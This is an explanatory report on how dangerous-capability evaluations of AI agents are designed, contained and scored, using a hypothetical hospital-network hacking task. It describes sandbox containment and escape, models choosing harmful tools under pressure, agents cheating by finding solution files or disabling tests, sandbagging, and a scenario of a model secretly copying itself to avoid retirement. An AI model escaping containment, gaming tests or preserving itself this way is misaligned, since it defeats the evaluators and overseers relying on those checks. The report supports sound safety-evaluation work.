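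The hardest decision is how much human help to allow. A gang member could notice that the agent is stuck and tell it to try something else. To avoid the ambiguity of the TaskRabbit run, the evaluator withholds help in the main test and adds a second condition with fixed written hints, as Liu and colleagues did in AgentCyberRange. The hints contain only what someone with the gang's skills could have worked out.

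Six affordances with three options each give 729 possible environments, too many to test. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, suggest varying affordances from minimal to maximal to see how a model's behavior changes. For the hospital task, the minimal condition could be a single agent with no library, and the maximal one could add expert hints to everything in the main test. If the model fails even the maximal condition, the evaluator has some protection against having misjudged the gang's resources. If it succeeds only in that condition, the evaluator learns which resources to examine more closely.

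### Tools that execute and tools that only reply

When the agent in the hospital network types a command, a real machine runs it. If the command deletes a file, later commands that need the file will fail. The agent can also do things the evaluator never thought of, because the machine will run any valid command.

Other test environments use simulated tools, which perform no real action. Each tool has a name and a description, and when the agent calls it, the software returns text that someone prepared in advance or that another model writes on the spot. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses such tools to measure how readily models turn to dangerous actions. Its 5,874 tasks cover cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security.

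In each PropensityBench task, the agent has a job to do and can use either a safe tool or a harmful one. Its instructions say that both tools achieve the same result, and warn it not to use the harmful one because of specific bad consequences. When it calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message attributing the failure to the system behind the tool. The researchers then add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and record whether the agent switches to the harmful tool.

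Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure on a measure of the tendency to choose harmful tools. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had bland ones, although the tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same.

Simulation works here because the researchers wanted to know what a model would choose if it had a dangerous ability, so they could assume the ability and avoid the danger. The 79.0% is therefore informative about Gemini's choices when the safe route kept failing, but it doesn't measure whether Gemini could carry out a cyberattack. A hospital test built this way would be worthless as a capability test, because a tool named "copy patient database" that always returned some records would give the agent the very skill that the gang lacks.

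Partly simulated environments are harder to judge. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey of 40 benchmarks by Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), concludes that the realism of an environment systematically affects how safe agents appear. Most of the benchmarks used sandboxed and constrained settings. The survey also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that these ranked the models in a consistent order. This result gives only limited support to the point about realism, because the four benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, and a model could easily do well on one kind and badly on another.

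### Keeping the agent contained

In the hospital task, an AI agent has to attack computers, so the evaluator must make sure that the agent can attack only the six in the test. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the open-source software that AISI uses for this. METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have adopted parts of the software for their own tests.

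The toolkit extends Inspect, AISI's program for running evaluations. Its main design choice is to keep the model and Inspect itself outside the sandbox. Each step of a run then goes as follows:

1. The model, on its own servers, writes a request to run a command.
2. Inspect receives the request and sends the command into the sandbox.
3. A machine in the sandbox executes it.
4. Inspect collects the output and returns it to the model, which decides what to do next.

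Inspect starts everything that happens inside the sandbox, and the evaluator can keep the scoring program, the transcript and the passwords for the model's servers off the machines that the agent controls. If the whole agent ran inside the sandbox, the sandbox would need a connection to the model, which the evaluator would also have to secure. But AISI acknowledges that agents might in future use the sandbox to attack Inspect, and says it is considering how to prevent this.

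AISI's guidance grades isolation along three axes. *Tooling* isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. *Host* isolation keeps the model from escaping to or compromising the computer that runs the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet. An evaluator can be strict on one axis and relaxed on another. For example, a test of online research may need an open network but no code execution.

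The hospital task needs the opposite combination. Tooling isolation is loose because the agent may run any command on the machines it controls, but host isolation is strict. The toolkit can build sandboxes with Docker Compose, for sets of containers; Kubernetes, for larger environments that scale with demand; or Proxmox, for virtual machines. AISI recommends Proxmox for high-risk evaluations because its virtual machines provide strong isolation. Each virtual machine has its own operating system core, whereas containers share the host's. The evaluator chooses Proxmox and runs it on dedicated hardware.

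The six machines can reach one another and the offline library, but have no route to the internet or the evaluator's office network. Before the first run and after every change to the set-up, the evaluator confirms from inside each machine that outside connections fail. An alarm goes off if any traffic leaves the test network, and a named person has the authority to stop the run. Similarly, AISI intends its guidance to support case-by-case decisions that technical leads make with the senior people responsible for a test.

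AISI says its main current concern is accidental damage to infrastructure, a focus that looks too narrow after OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026. AISI also tests whether agents can escape from sandboxes, and it expects that more capable models and higher-stakes tests will require more secure sandboxes.

Isolation can also change what a test measures. Cutting off the internet protects everyone outside the sandbox, but it removes an affordance that the gang would have. The offline library only partly replaces it. To restore full access, an evaluator has to strengthen the other protections first. Otherwise, the evaluator has to accept a score that is probably too low and say so.

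### Scoring, and proof that the task is possible

The evaluator hides a random string, called a *flag*, in the record the agent has to retrieve. AISI uses this format extensively because a program can check the answer and it suits tasks of many kinds and difficulties. Each run gets a new flag, so an agent cannot succeed by remembering one from its training data or an earlier attempt.

A score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. AISI therefore recommends giving partial credit or dividing hard tasks into milestones, so that evaluators can see when a model is nearing a threshold before it crosses it. In the hospital task, the main score is whether the agent submits the flag, and a second score records how many of the four stages it completed. The evaluator uses the second score only to find where agents get stuck. It doesn't use that score to estimate the success rate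 of the whole attack, because Højmark and colleagues found errors in such estimates.

UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises evaluators to report a pass-or-fail outcome as an accuracy with its standard error. If the agent gets the flag in 3 of 20 runs on the same network, its success rate is 15%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

The evaluator has to show that the task is possible before the test results can be meaningful. A colleague who did not build the network writes a script that completes all four stages with the same login, tools and time that the agent will have. The script has to work in the finished sandbox, because isolation can break a task. For instance, if the web application normally loads a component from the internet, it may stop working offline, and every model will then fail regardless of its ability.

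Sehwag and colleagues automated this check in PropensityBench. They described each scenario as a set of states with permitted moves between them, and used an algorithm to confirm that a path led to the goal. This is practical when the designers have written every possible move. Six real machines have far too many states to list, so the evaluator has to run the solution to see whether it works.

The colleague also looks for ways to get the flag without the skills the task should require. A copy might remain in a set-up file, or the starting login might mistakenly give direct access to the database. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may find solution files left in the environment, look up answers online or disable tests they are failing. It recommends turning off internet access where it is not essential, sandboxing carefully and using language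 models to scan transcripts for cheating.

An unexpected solution can be legitimate. If the agent discovers an unknown flaw in the web application, it has shown more ability than the task required, because the same flaw would work against a real hospital that runs the same software. The evaluator should count this as a success, but should discard a run in which the agent finds the flag in a leftover set-up file, since that flag exists only as part of the test. The evaluator usually has to read the transcript to tell which of these happened.

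### Comparing the agent with people

A 15% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task. AISI's list of things to decide when measuring human performance includes the participants' expertise, time limit, internet access and any incentive to do well.

The evaluator chooses participants' level of expertise based on the threat model. Ten IT workers with no security training stand in for the gang, and five professional penetration testers stand in for the intruder it would otherwise hire. Each participant has one working day, the same starting login and offline library as the agent, and a bonus for finding the flag. If most of the professionals succeed and none of the IT workers do, the task probably does contain the gang's bottleneck. If many of the IT workers also succeed, an agent's success would matter much less, because the gang could already do the task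 without it.

The Network's guidance recommends statistically robust human baselines, and fifteen people are far too few for that. Even if all ten IT workers fail, that is no stronger evidence of inability than ten failed runs by an agent. Small baselines are common because skilled testers are expensive, but evaluators should avoid using them to set precise thresholds.

### Dry runs and records

The Network published its guidance in July 2026 for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers automated evaluations, which score answers without a person judging each one. It expressly excludes tests of agents, although it notes that many of its recommendations apply to agents too. For agent reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration, it refers readers to other documents, including draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The Network has yet to set out how to isolate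 an agent, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the Network's further work will pay particular attention to agentic capabilities.

One of these is to separate the tasks used for *tuning*, in which evaluators adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, from the tasks used for the final result. Otherwise the adjustments may fit those particular tasks and make the model look better than it is. The Network suggests three sets with no overlap:

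- an exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until tuning has finished.

The hospital evaluator cannot split a single network, so builds 20 versions with different layouts and flaws. The Network's proportions would assign two to exploration, 14 to tuning and only four to the final result. Running the agent 25 times on each of those four would give 100 runs but little evidence about how it would perform on a fifth hospital, because all the attempts on one network face the same weaknesses. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. With so few environments, the evaluator could reasonably tune on six and keep 12 for the final result.

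Dry runs begin on the two exploratory networks. The Network recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until the set-up works, and reading the transcripts, especially those of failed runs. The evaluator might find, for example, that a tool cuts off long outputs, so the agent never sees half of the files on the server. Checking the model on a few tasks with published results is also useful, because a provider may serve a degraded version, such as one with a shorter context length, which an overall score would not reveal.

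AISI does as much of this as possible before it has access to the model, including writing and reviewing the methods, baselines, scoring rules and format of the results. It compares this practice to preregistration in other sciences. It leaves the final prompts and settings until later because it can't tune them without the model. Preregistration saves time when a release is close. In the hospital task, it would also stop the evaluator from deciding, after seeing the scores, that the hints had been part of the main test.

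For the final runs, the Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the environment. They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, including whether safeguards were on. They should label each run as debugging or final, since they could otherwise mix up the two or report only the most convenient runs. If a model mentions that it may be in a test, evaluators should report that next to the score.

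The hospital evaluator also keeps two records that a question-and-answer test would not need, one of all traffic on the test network and one of every alarm from the monitoring software. Both go to a machine that the agent cannot reach. The evaluator can use them to check the agent's account of what it did against what the machines received.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets firmer requirements. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show compliance by other means. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.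 The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories to the Code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and the context in which people are expected to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools.

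The hospital evaluator could probably meet the first standard for a group of amateurs, though perhaps not for a state. Elsewhere the Code describes one kind of attacker precisely, as outsiders roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million for a single operation. The elicitation standard gives no such figures and leaves the description to the developer's own risk scenario, so a developer that assumes a weak attacker has an easier standard to meet.

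The second standard affects the list of affordances. If the developer plans to sell the model inside an agent that can browse the web, an evaluation without browsing would probably not meet the standard. The standard also covers integrations already used with similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model.

The Code requires *external validity*, meaning that results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. It does not require evaluators to use the real internet or any other particular environment. Developers may show external validity by documenting the environment, how it differs from the real world and how diverse it is. For the hospital task, the documentation would have to mention the missing security staff and the offline library. The Code's definition does not explicitly require developers to estimate how much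 such differences change the score, which is much harder than listing them.

Evaluation teams must also have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its chains of thought, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They must have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with the same kind of access. This is not required if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable.

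These requirements apply to the full risk assessment a developer carries out before release and repeats under certain conditions. Between full assessments, the Code allows "lighter-touch" evaluations that don't have to meet the requirements, so a published score from one of these evaluations may come from much weaker elicitation.

The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, including the time to design or adapt them, debug them, run them and analyse the results. AISI's most intensive tests, which can include expert red-teaming and trials with people, take several weeks alone. An outside team could probably run the hospital task in 20 days if the networks, reference solutions and human baseline already existed, but it would struggle if it also had to create them.

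## Experiments that change the agent's compute, tools and scaffold

The hospital evaluator had to choose a token budget, a scaffold and a set of tools without knowing how much each choice would affect the score. Several groups have measured such effects by testing the same models under different conditions. Changing the budget or the scaffold has moved scores by more than ten percentage points. The effects vary too much between tasks and models for anyone to correct an old score by adding a fixed amount.

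### How a cap turns an unfinished attempt into a failure

Suppose an agent makes five attempts to break into a server. With no token limit, four would succeed, after 2, 8, 22 and 41 million tokens, and the fifth never would. If an evaluator stops every attempt at 10 million tokens, only two succeed, a success rate of 40%. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the rate is 80%. Two of the three failures at the lower cap would have succeeded with more tokens, but the evaluator can't distinguish them from the third in the results.

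McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write this as a formula. If attempt $i$ ends with a score of $s_i$ and first reaches that score after $\kappa_i$ tokens, then its score under a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S_i(t) = s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The last term equals 1 if the agent succeeded within the budget and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all attempts at each budget gives a curve of performance against budget. An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs if the agent would have worked the same way under a shorter limit. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with a larger budget.

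Until late 2025, cyber evaluators had some reason to ignore this problem, because most models plateaued quickly when they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true by testing models released before and during November 2025 on subsets of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also gave the models a way to keep track of a longer history than fit in their context. Success rates rose for older and newer models, but the newer ones made better use of the extra budget.

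AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its hypothetical example of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling adds about five points. If that rate continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

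A single long run is not very expensive. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, although a few of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. Ruling out rare successes would cost much more. An upper limit of 2% on the success rate requires 149 straight failures per task, and that many attempts at all 71 tasks would cost more than $100,000. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

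Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Imagine 20 attempts at each of three caps:

| Cap | Cost per attempt | Successes in 20 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2 | 1 | $40 |
| Medium | $5 | 5 | $20 |
| High | $12 | 6 | $40 |

The medium cap is the best value, and AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult tasks. Choosing the best-value cap is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost someone who has many possible targets and wants to economise, but a poor way to find the limit of what a model can do. Someone who wants to get into one particular hospital may be willing to pay for the high cap, and the sixth success is evidence that this could be worthwhile.

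### Which tasks benefit from more compute

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran a much larger experiment to see whether the effect extends beyond hacking. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted 398 tasks from five benchmarks, ten times per task, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

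All runs used the same simple scaffold. When the history grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half only an acknowledgement. A separate model ended the run if it classified the last three or more answers as essentially the same.

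The table compares the budget that published evaluations usually allow with the budget in this experiment. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Working in a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
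| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks.

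A small gain from extra compute can mean that the usual budget was already generous, as on SWE-Bench Pro, or that more compute does little for the task. On HealthBench, where an agent can't check its answers to clinical questions, multiplying a tiny usual budget by more than 600 made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research published in the summer of 2026, suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

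The summary also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, which start from the top of the usual range instead of 1 million. An evaluator who used a cap near the bottom of the range would therefore have considerably underestimated the agent's performance on these benchmarks.

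Agents keep improving with more compute for longer on cyber tasks than on most others. McFadyen and colleagues included data on 10 models that each attempted AISI's 71 hacking exercises five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All 10 were still improving at the limit. Models counted as still improving if they gained even one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so some may have had little left to gain. Three of the five models tested on a simulated company network were also still improving at 100 million tokens.

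### Why the cap changes the apparent speed of progress

A cap lowers newer models' results more than older models', because it cuts off the longest tasks first and newer models would otherwise do better on those tasks.

For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. This minimum was higher for tasks that take people longer, which suggests that the extra tokens were not simply wasted. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The natural reading is that tokens grow as human time raised to that power, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's illustration, in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on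 a one-hour task. The full analysis was still to come, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as its 80% *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

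The 14-hour estimate appears to be an extrapolation, because the longest task in this set took 12 hours when AISI described it in a May 2026 post. In the same post, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly 100% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. A two-hour horizon at that budget does not fit those two models well, though it may describe the fitted trend for frontier models as a group.

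The estimated rate of progress also depended on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every five months under the low cap, they would double about every three months under the high one. Governments that use the trend for planning would get quite different forecasts from the same models and tasks, depending on the cap. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets.

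AISI also examined how newer models had improved, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved those tasks more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. They did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Feedback, second tries and parallel attempts

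The same number of tokens can produce different scores depending on how the agent is allowed to use them. McFadyen and colleagues gave their models many chances to answer, which raised scores on all five main benchmarks. Telling the models whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25 percentage points with this feedback and nine without it.

Whether feedback makes a test more realistic depends on the harm. An intruder usually finds out immediately whether a password works, so it is reasonable to tell a hacking agent when it has succeeded. Someone trying to make a pathogen might wait weeks to learn that a step had failed, so instant feedback in a test of that threat would make an agent look more useful than it is.

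The runs without feedback also overstate performance in a less obvious way. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, even though the model had no way of knowing which one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores fell the most because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user who received 12 answers and could not check them would get results closer to the lower scores.

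An evaluator can also divide a budget among several independent attempts. With ten short attempts instead of one long one, the chance of solving a question on Humanity's Last Exam at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, it rose only from 66% to 72%, and splitting the budget helped only once the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each attempt ended before the agent had made much progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short attempts, but the comparison used only 12 problems, too few to support a firm conclusion.

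For the hospital task, then, "$2,000 of compute" does not fully specify the gang's resources, because the gang could spend it on one agent that runs for a long time or on dozens that run briefly. The evaluator should try more than one way of dividing the budget, since the best one depends on the model and cannot be inferred from another benchmark.

### Changing the scaffold

All of these results come from one scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the effect of changing the scaffold. GAIA is a set of everyday research tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. Starace, an independent researcher, published his hypotheses before collecting the data.

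He compared three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*, in which one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools
- *Planner-Actor-Rater*, in which one role breaks up the task, another carries it out and a third reviews the work
- *planner-then-executor*, in which the model writes a full plan and then follows it with a fresh prompt.

Five models each attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times with each scaffold. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

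The largest effect was on Opus, which answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. An evaluator who tried only ReAct would have greatly underestimated Opus as an assistant. GPT-5.5's results on the same questions varied by only six points.

The 28-point gap for Opus is less certain than it looks because it leaves out many runs with the two more structured scaffolds. Those runs ended when Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's published software could not read. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Leaving them out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with Opus's ability. But the error occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the missing runs may have been harder than average. In that case, the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

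The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser that remembered its state between steps, while the other scaffolds had web search and a text editor. The gap therefore combines the effects of the scaffold and the tools. The two structured scaffolds, which had identical tools, helped Opus by similar amounts in Starace's regression, so much of the gap could have come from the tools.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With the faulty runs left out, this was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and three for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Better models may not need help with easy work, but the harder questions are more like the tasks that matter for dangerous capabilities. On those questions, the best Anthropic model still depended heavily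 on its scaffold.

No single scaffold was best in every case. Planner-then-executor was the most accurate for Gemini on the harder questions, but with Haiku it scored only 23% on the easier ones. Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions for the Anthropic models, but its advantage for the other two was small enough to be due to chance.

Trying another scaffold requires no training and can save money. On the harder questions, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with nine for Planner-Actor-Rater and six for planner-then-executor. Gemini with planner-then-executor cost about $0.23 per correct answer, while Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20, based on token counts rather than billed amounts. An evaluator who tests a model with only one scaffold is assuming that an attacker won't try others, even though an attacker could probably afford to.

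Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. He also used questions whose answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. His scores are therefore poor estimates of what these models can do at their best. The comparison between scaffolds is less affected because he tested them all under the same conditions.

### Scaffolds and safety scores

Scaffolds had a much smaller average effect in another large experiment, which measured how models respond to questions about safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models 2,617 test items, first directly and then through three scaffolds. The items came from four benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, *sycophancy* (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, the analysis covered 60,112 responses.

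ReAct and a scaffold with a second agent as critic each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. A *map-reduce* scaffold, which splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate worker and combines the replies, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

The larger drop probably happened because most of the items were multiple-choice and the scaffold often failed to pass the answer options on to the workers. The workers then answered an open question, and the last step had to match their replies to the options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing otherwise identical items from multiple-choice to open-ended moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on four of the five benchmarks tested, in different directions. The two formats also used different scoring methods,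 so these changes do not show that the models became more or less safe.

The averages hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce worsened Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and improved Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8 points, neither of which a developer could have predicted from the average.

The small average effects of ReAct and the critic do not show that safety scores carry over from chatbots to agents. The ReAct agent had only a calculator, a text search over its own prompt and a scratchpad, and it used a tool in about a quarter of its runs. It was still answering questions, with nothing in its environment to damage. On GAIA, an agent has to act to succeed, which may be why the scaffold made such a difference there.

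### Why answers may not predict actions

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do or which action is right. Predicting an agent's behaviour from the answers requires assuming that what the model says about a situation carries over to what it does when a scaffold lets it act, and that its behaviour in the situations tested carries over to the others it will meet.

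The paper focuses on the first assumption and compares a model answering a questionnaire with an agent at work. The two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing. In the paper's main example, a questionnaire describes a scenario in which the model works inside an AI company, an email says the model's weights will be retired tomorrow, and the model could secretly copy itself. The questionnaire then asks whether the model would do so.

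An agent in that position would receive much messier input, which might include messages from colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about upgrading to a new version and a folder of deployment files. It would have to notice for itself that the upgrade means its own replacement and that it could copy itself. A model could therefore give an alarming answer to the questionnaire but never encounter the decision at work, or give a reassuring answer but behave badly in a situation that it did not recognise as the one in the question.

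This argument makes it unwise to assume that the answers are valid, but it does not show how often they are wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question empirical. The natural test would be to compare the same models' answers with their behavior as agents, to see whether the models with the best answers also behave best. Gringras's experiment is only a partial test because his agents had so little to do.

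The paper sets aside capability tests, but a similar gap is likely there. A model might correctly describe how to move through a hospital network and then get lost in a real one, or describe it poorly and still succeed through trial and error. Testers therefore have to run the task to find out whether a model can do it.

Government testers from eight countries and the European Commission found in a joint exercise that turning questions into agent tasks is difficult. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other led by the UK on cybersecurity. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents more than to measure particular models.

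The fraud and leakage strand used 79 tasks for each risk. Few public agent benchmarks were available, so the testers adapted some tasks from chatbot tests by changing questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions to do it and supplying suitable tools. The tools were simulated. In some of the original tasks, a language model generated each tool's reply during the test. The testers replaced this with fixed code because the environment could otherwise have varied between runs, and results in different languages would not have been comparable.

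Two agents attempted the tasks in English and up to eight other languages. Two other models judged the results, and people then checked them. A test can easily mix ability with safety, as happened in the scoring of one type of task. The request was harmless but easy to handle in a harmful way, such as posting a file of messages that contained a password. An agent failed if it posted the password, but it could also fail because it couldn't use the tools, so a weak agent could appear unsafe. Refusals can cause a similar error by making an agent appear less able than it is.

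### Separating better elicitation from luck

If scaffolds matter this much, evaluators should try several and keep the best. Starace cites earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. But the more set-ups an evaluator tries on the same tasks, the more likely it is that the best score is partly due to luck.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 scaffolds on 40 hacking tasks, and each has a true success rate of 30%. Their measured scores will still differ by chance, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. If these chance variations are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 43% on average. An evaluator who reports that figure will appear to have raised the model's success rate by 13 points, although all the scaffolds are equally good. On 40 new tasks of the same kind, the top-scoring scaffold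 would score 30% on average.

The Network's guidance warns that tuning can also fit a set-up to the particular test tasks. For instance, an instruction to check for default passwords would help on any of the 40 tasks that have them, but much less against hospitals that have changed theirs.

In July 2025, AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* with the aim of making risk assessments better calibrated. Whatever the details of the procedure, an experiment of this kind needs separate tasks for tuning and for the final result. For the 20 scaffolds, a sound version would run as follows:

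1. Before testing, choose a simple baseline set-up, the changes to try and the budget for each attempt.
2. Divide the tasks into a tuning set and a test set, and keep close variants of the same task together.
3. Choose one set-up using the tuning set only, then stop changing it.
4. Run both the baseline and the chosen set-up on the test set with equal budgets, several times per task.
5. Report the difference between them, with its uncertainty, next to the final score.

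Evaluators can easily forget to run the baseline on the test set. Without that comparison, they can't tell from the final score whether the tuning helped, because the test tasks may be easier than the tuning tasks.

Equal effort on scaffolds is important when comparing models. Starace notes that METR spent two or three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main paper on time horizons and did less for the others. METR had a good practical reason, since nobody can spend three weeks on every model, but part of any difference between those two models and the rest could come from the engineers' work.

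When a score is used to set a limit on risk, overestimating it is usually less harmful than underestimating it, because an overestimate makes the developer more cautious than necessary. An inflated score becomes harmful if the developer uses it to argue that its elicitation was close to the best possible. If a 13-point "improvement" came from luck and no further progress followed, the result could look like evidence that the agent had reached its ceiling.

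### Old models and missing details in published research

These experiments would matter less if published evaluations generally tested current models and described the set-up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked whether academic papers do this. They found 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and used a language model to identify 18,574 that evaluated AI models in medicine, law, coding, education, science or a related field.

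For each paper, the study compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. It scored both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about four points per year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

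Much of the 10.45-point gap depends on assumptions about missing information. Most papers did not give a test date, so the audit generally used a date 180 days before publication. Many referred only to "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treated as a version of GPT-3.5. Assigning a version by date instead reduced the median gap to about nine points. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also take more care to use a recent model, so this figure may not apply to the other papers. It still seems safe to say that the typical paper tested a model some way behind the best available.

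The audit did not repeat any of the tests, so it cannot show how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a newer model. It covers academic research on ordinary applications, so its results do not apply directly to developers or government institutes, which often test models before release. Readers could be misled if they use these papers to judge what AI systems can do in general. By the audit's estimate, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class instead of the particular model tested.

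The set-up was often impossible to reconstruct. Only 18.4% of the papers with analysable full text gave the date of the test. Among 524 papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 111 reported whether it was on. When one of the other 413 reports that a model failed, readers cannot tell whether the reasoning mode, the feature most likely to help it, was off.

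## Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

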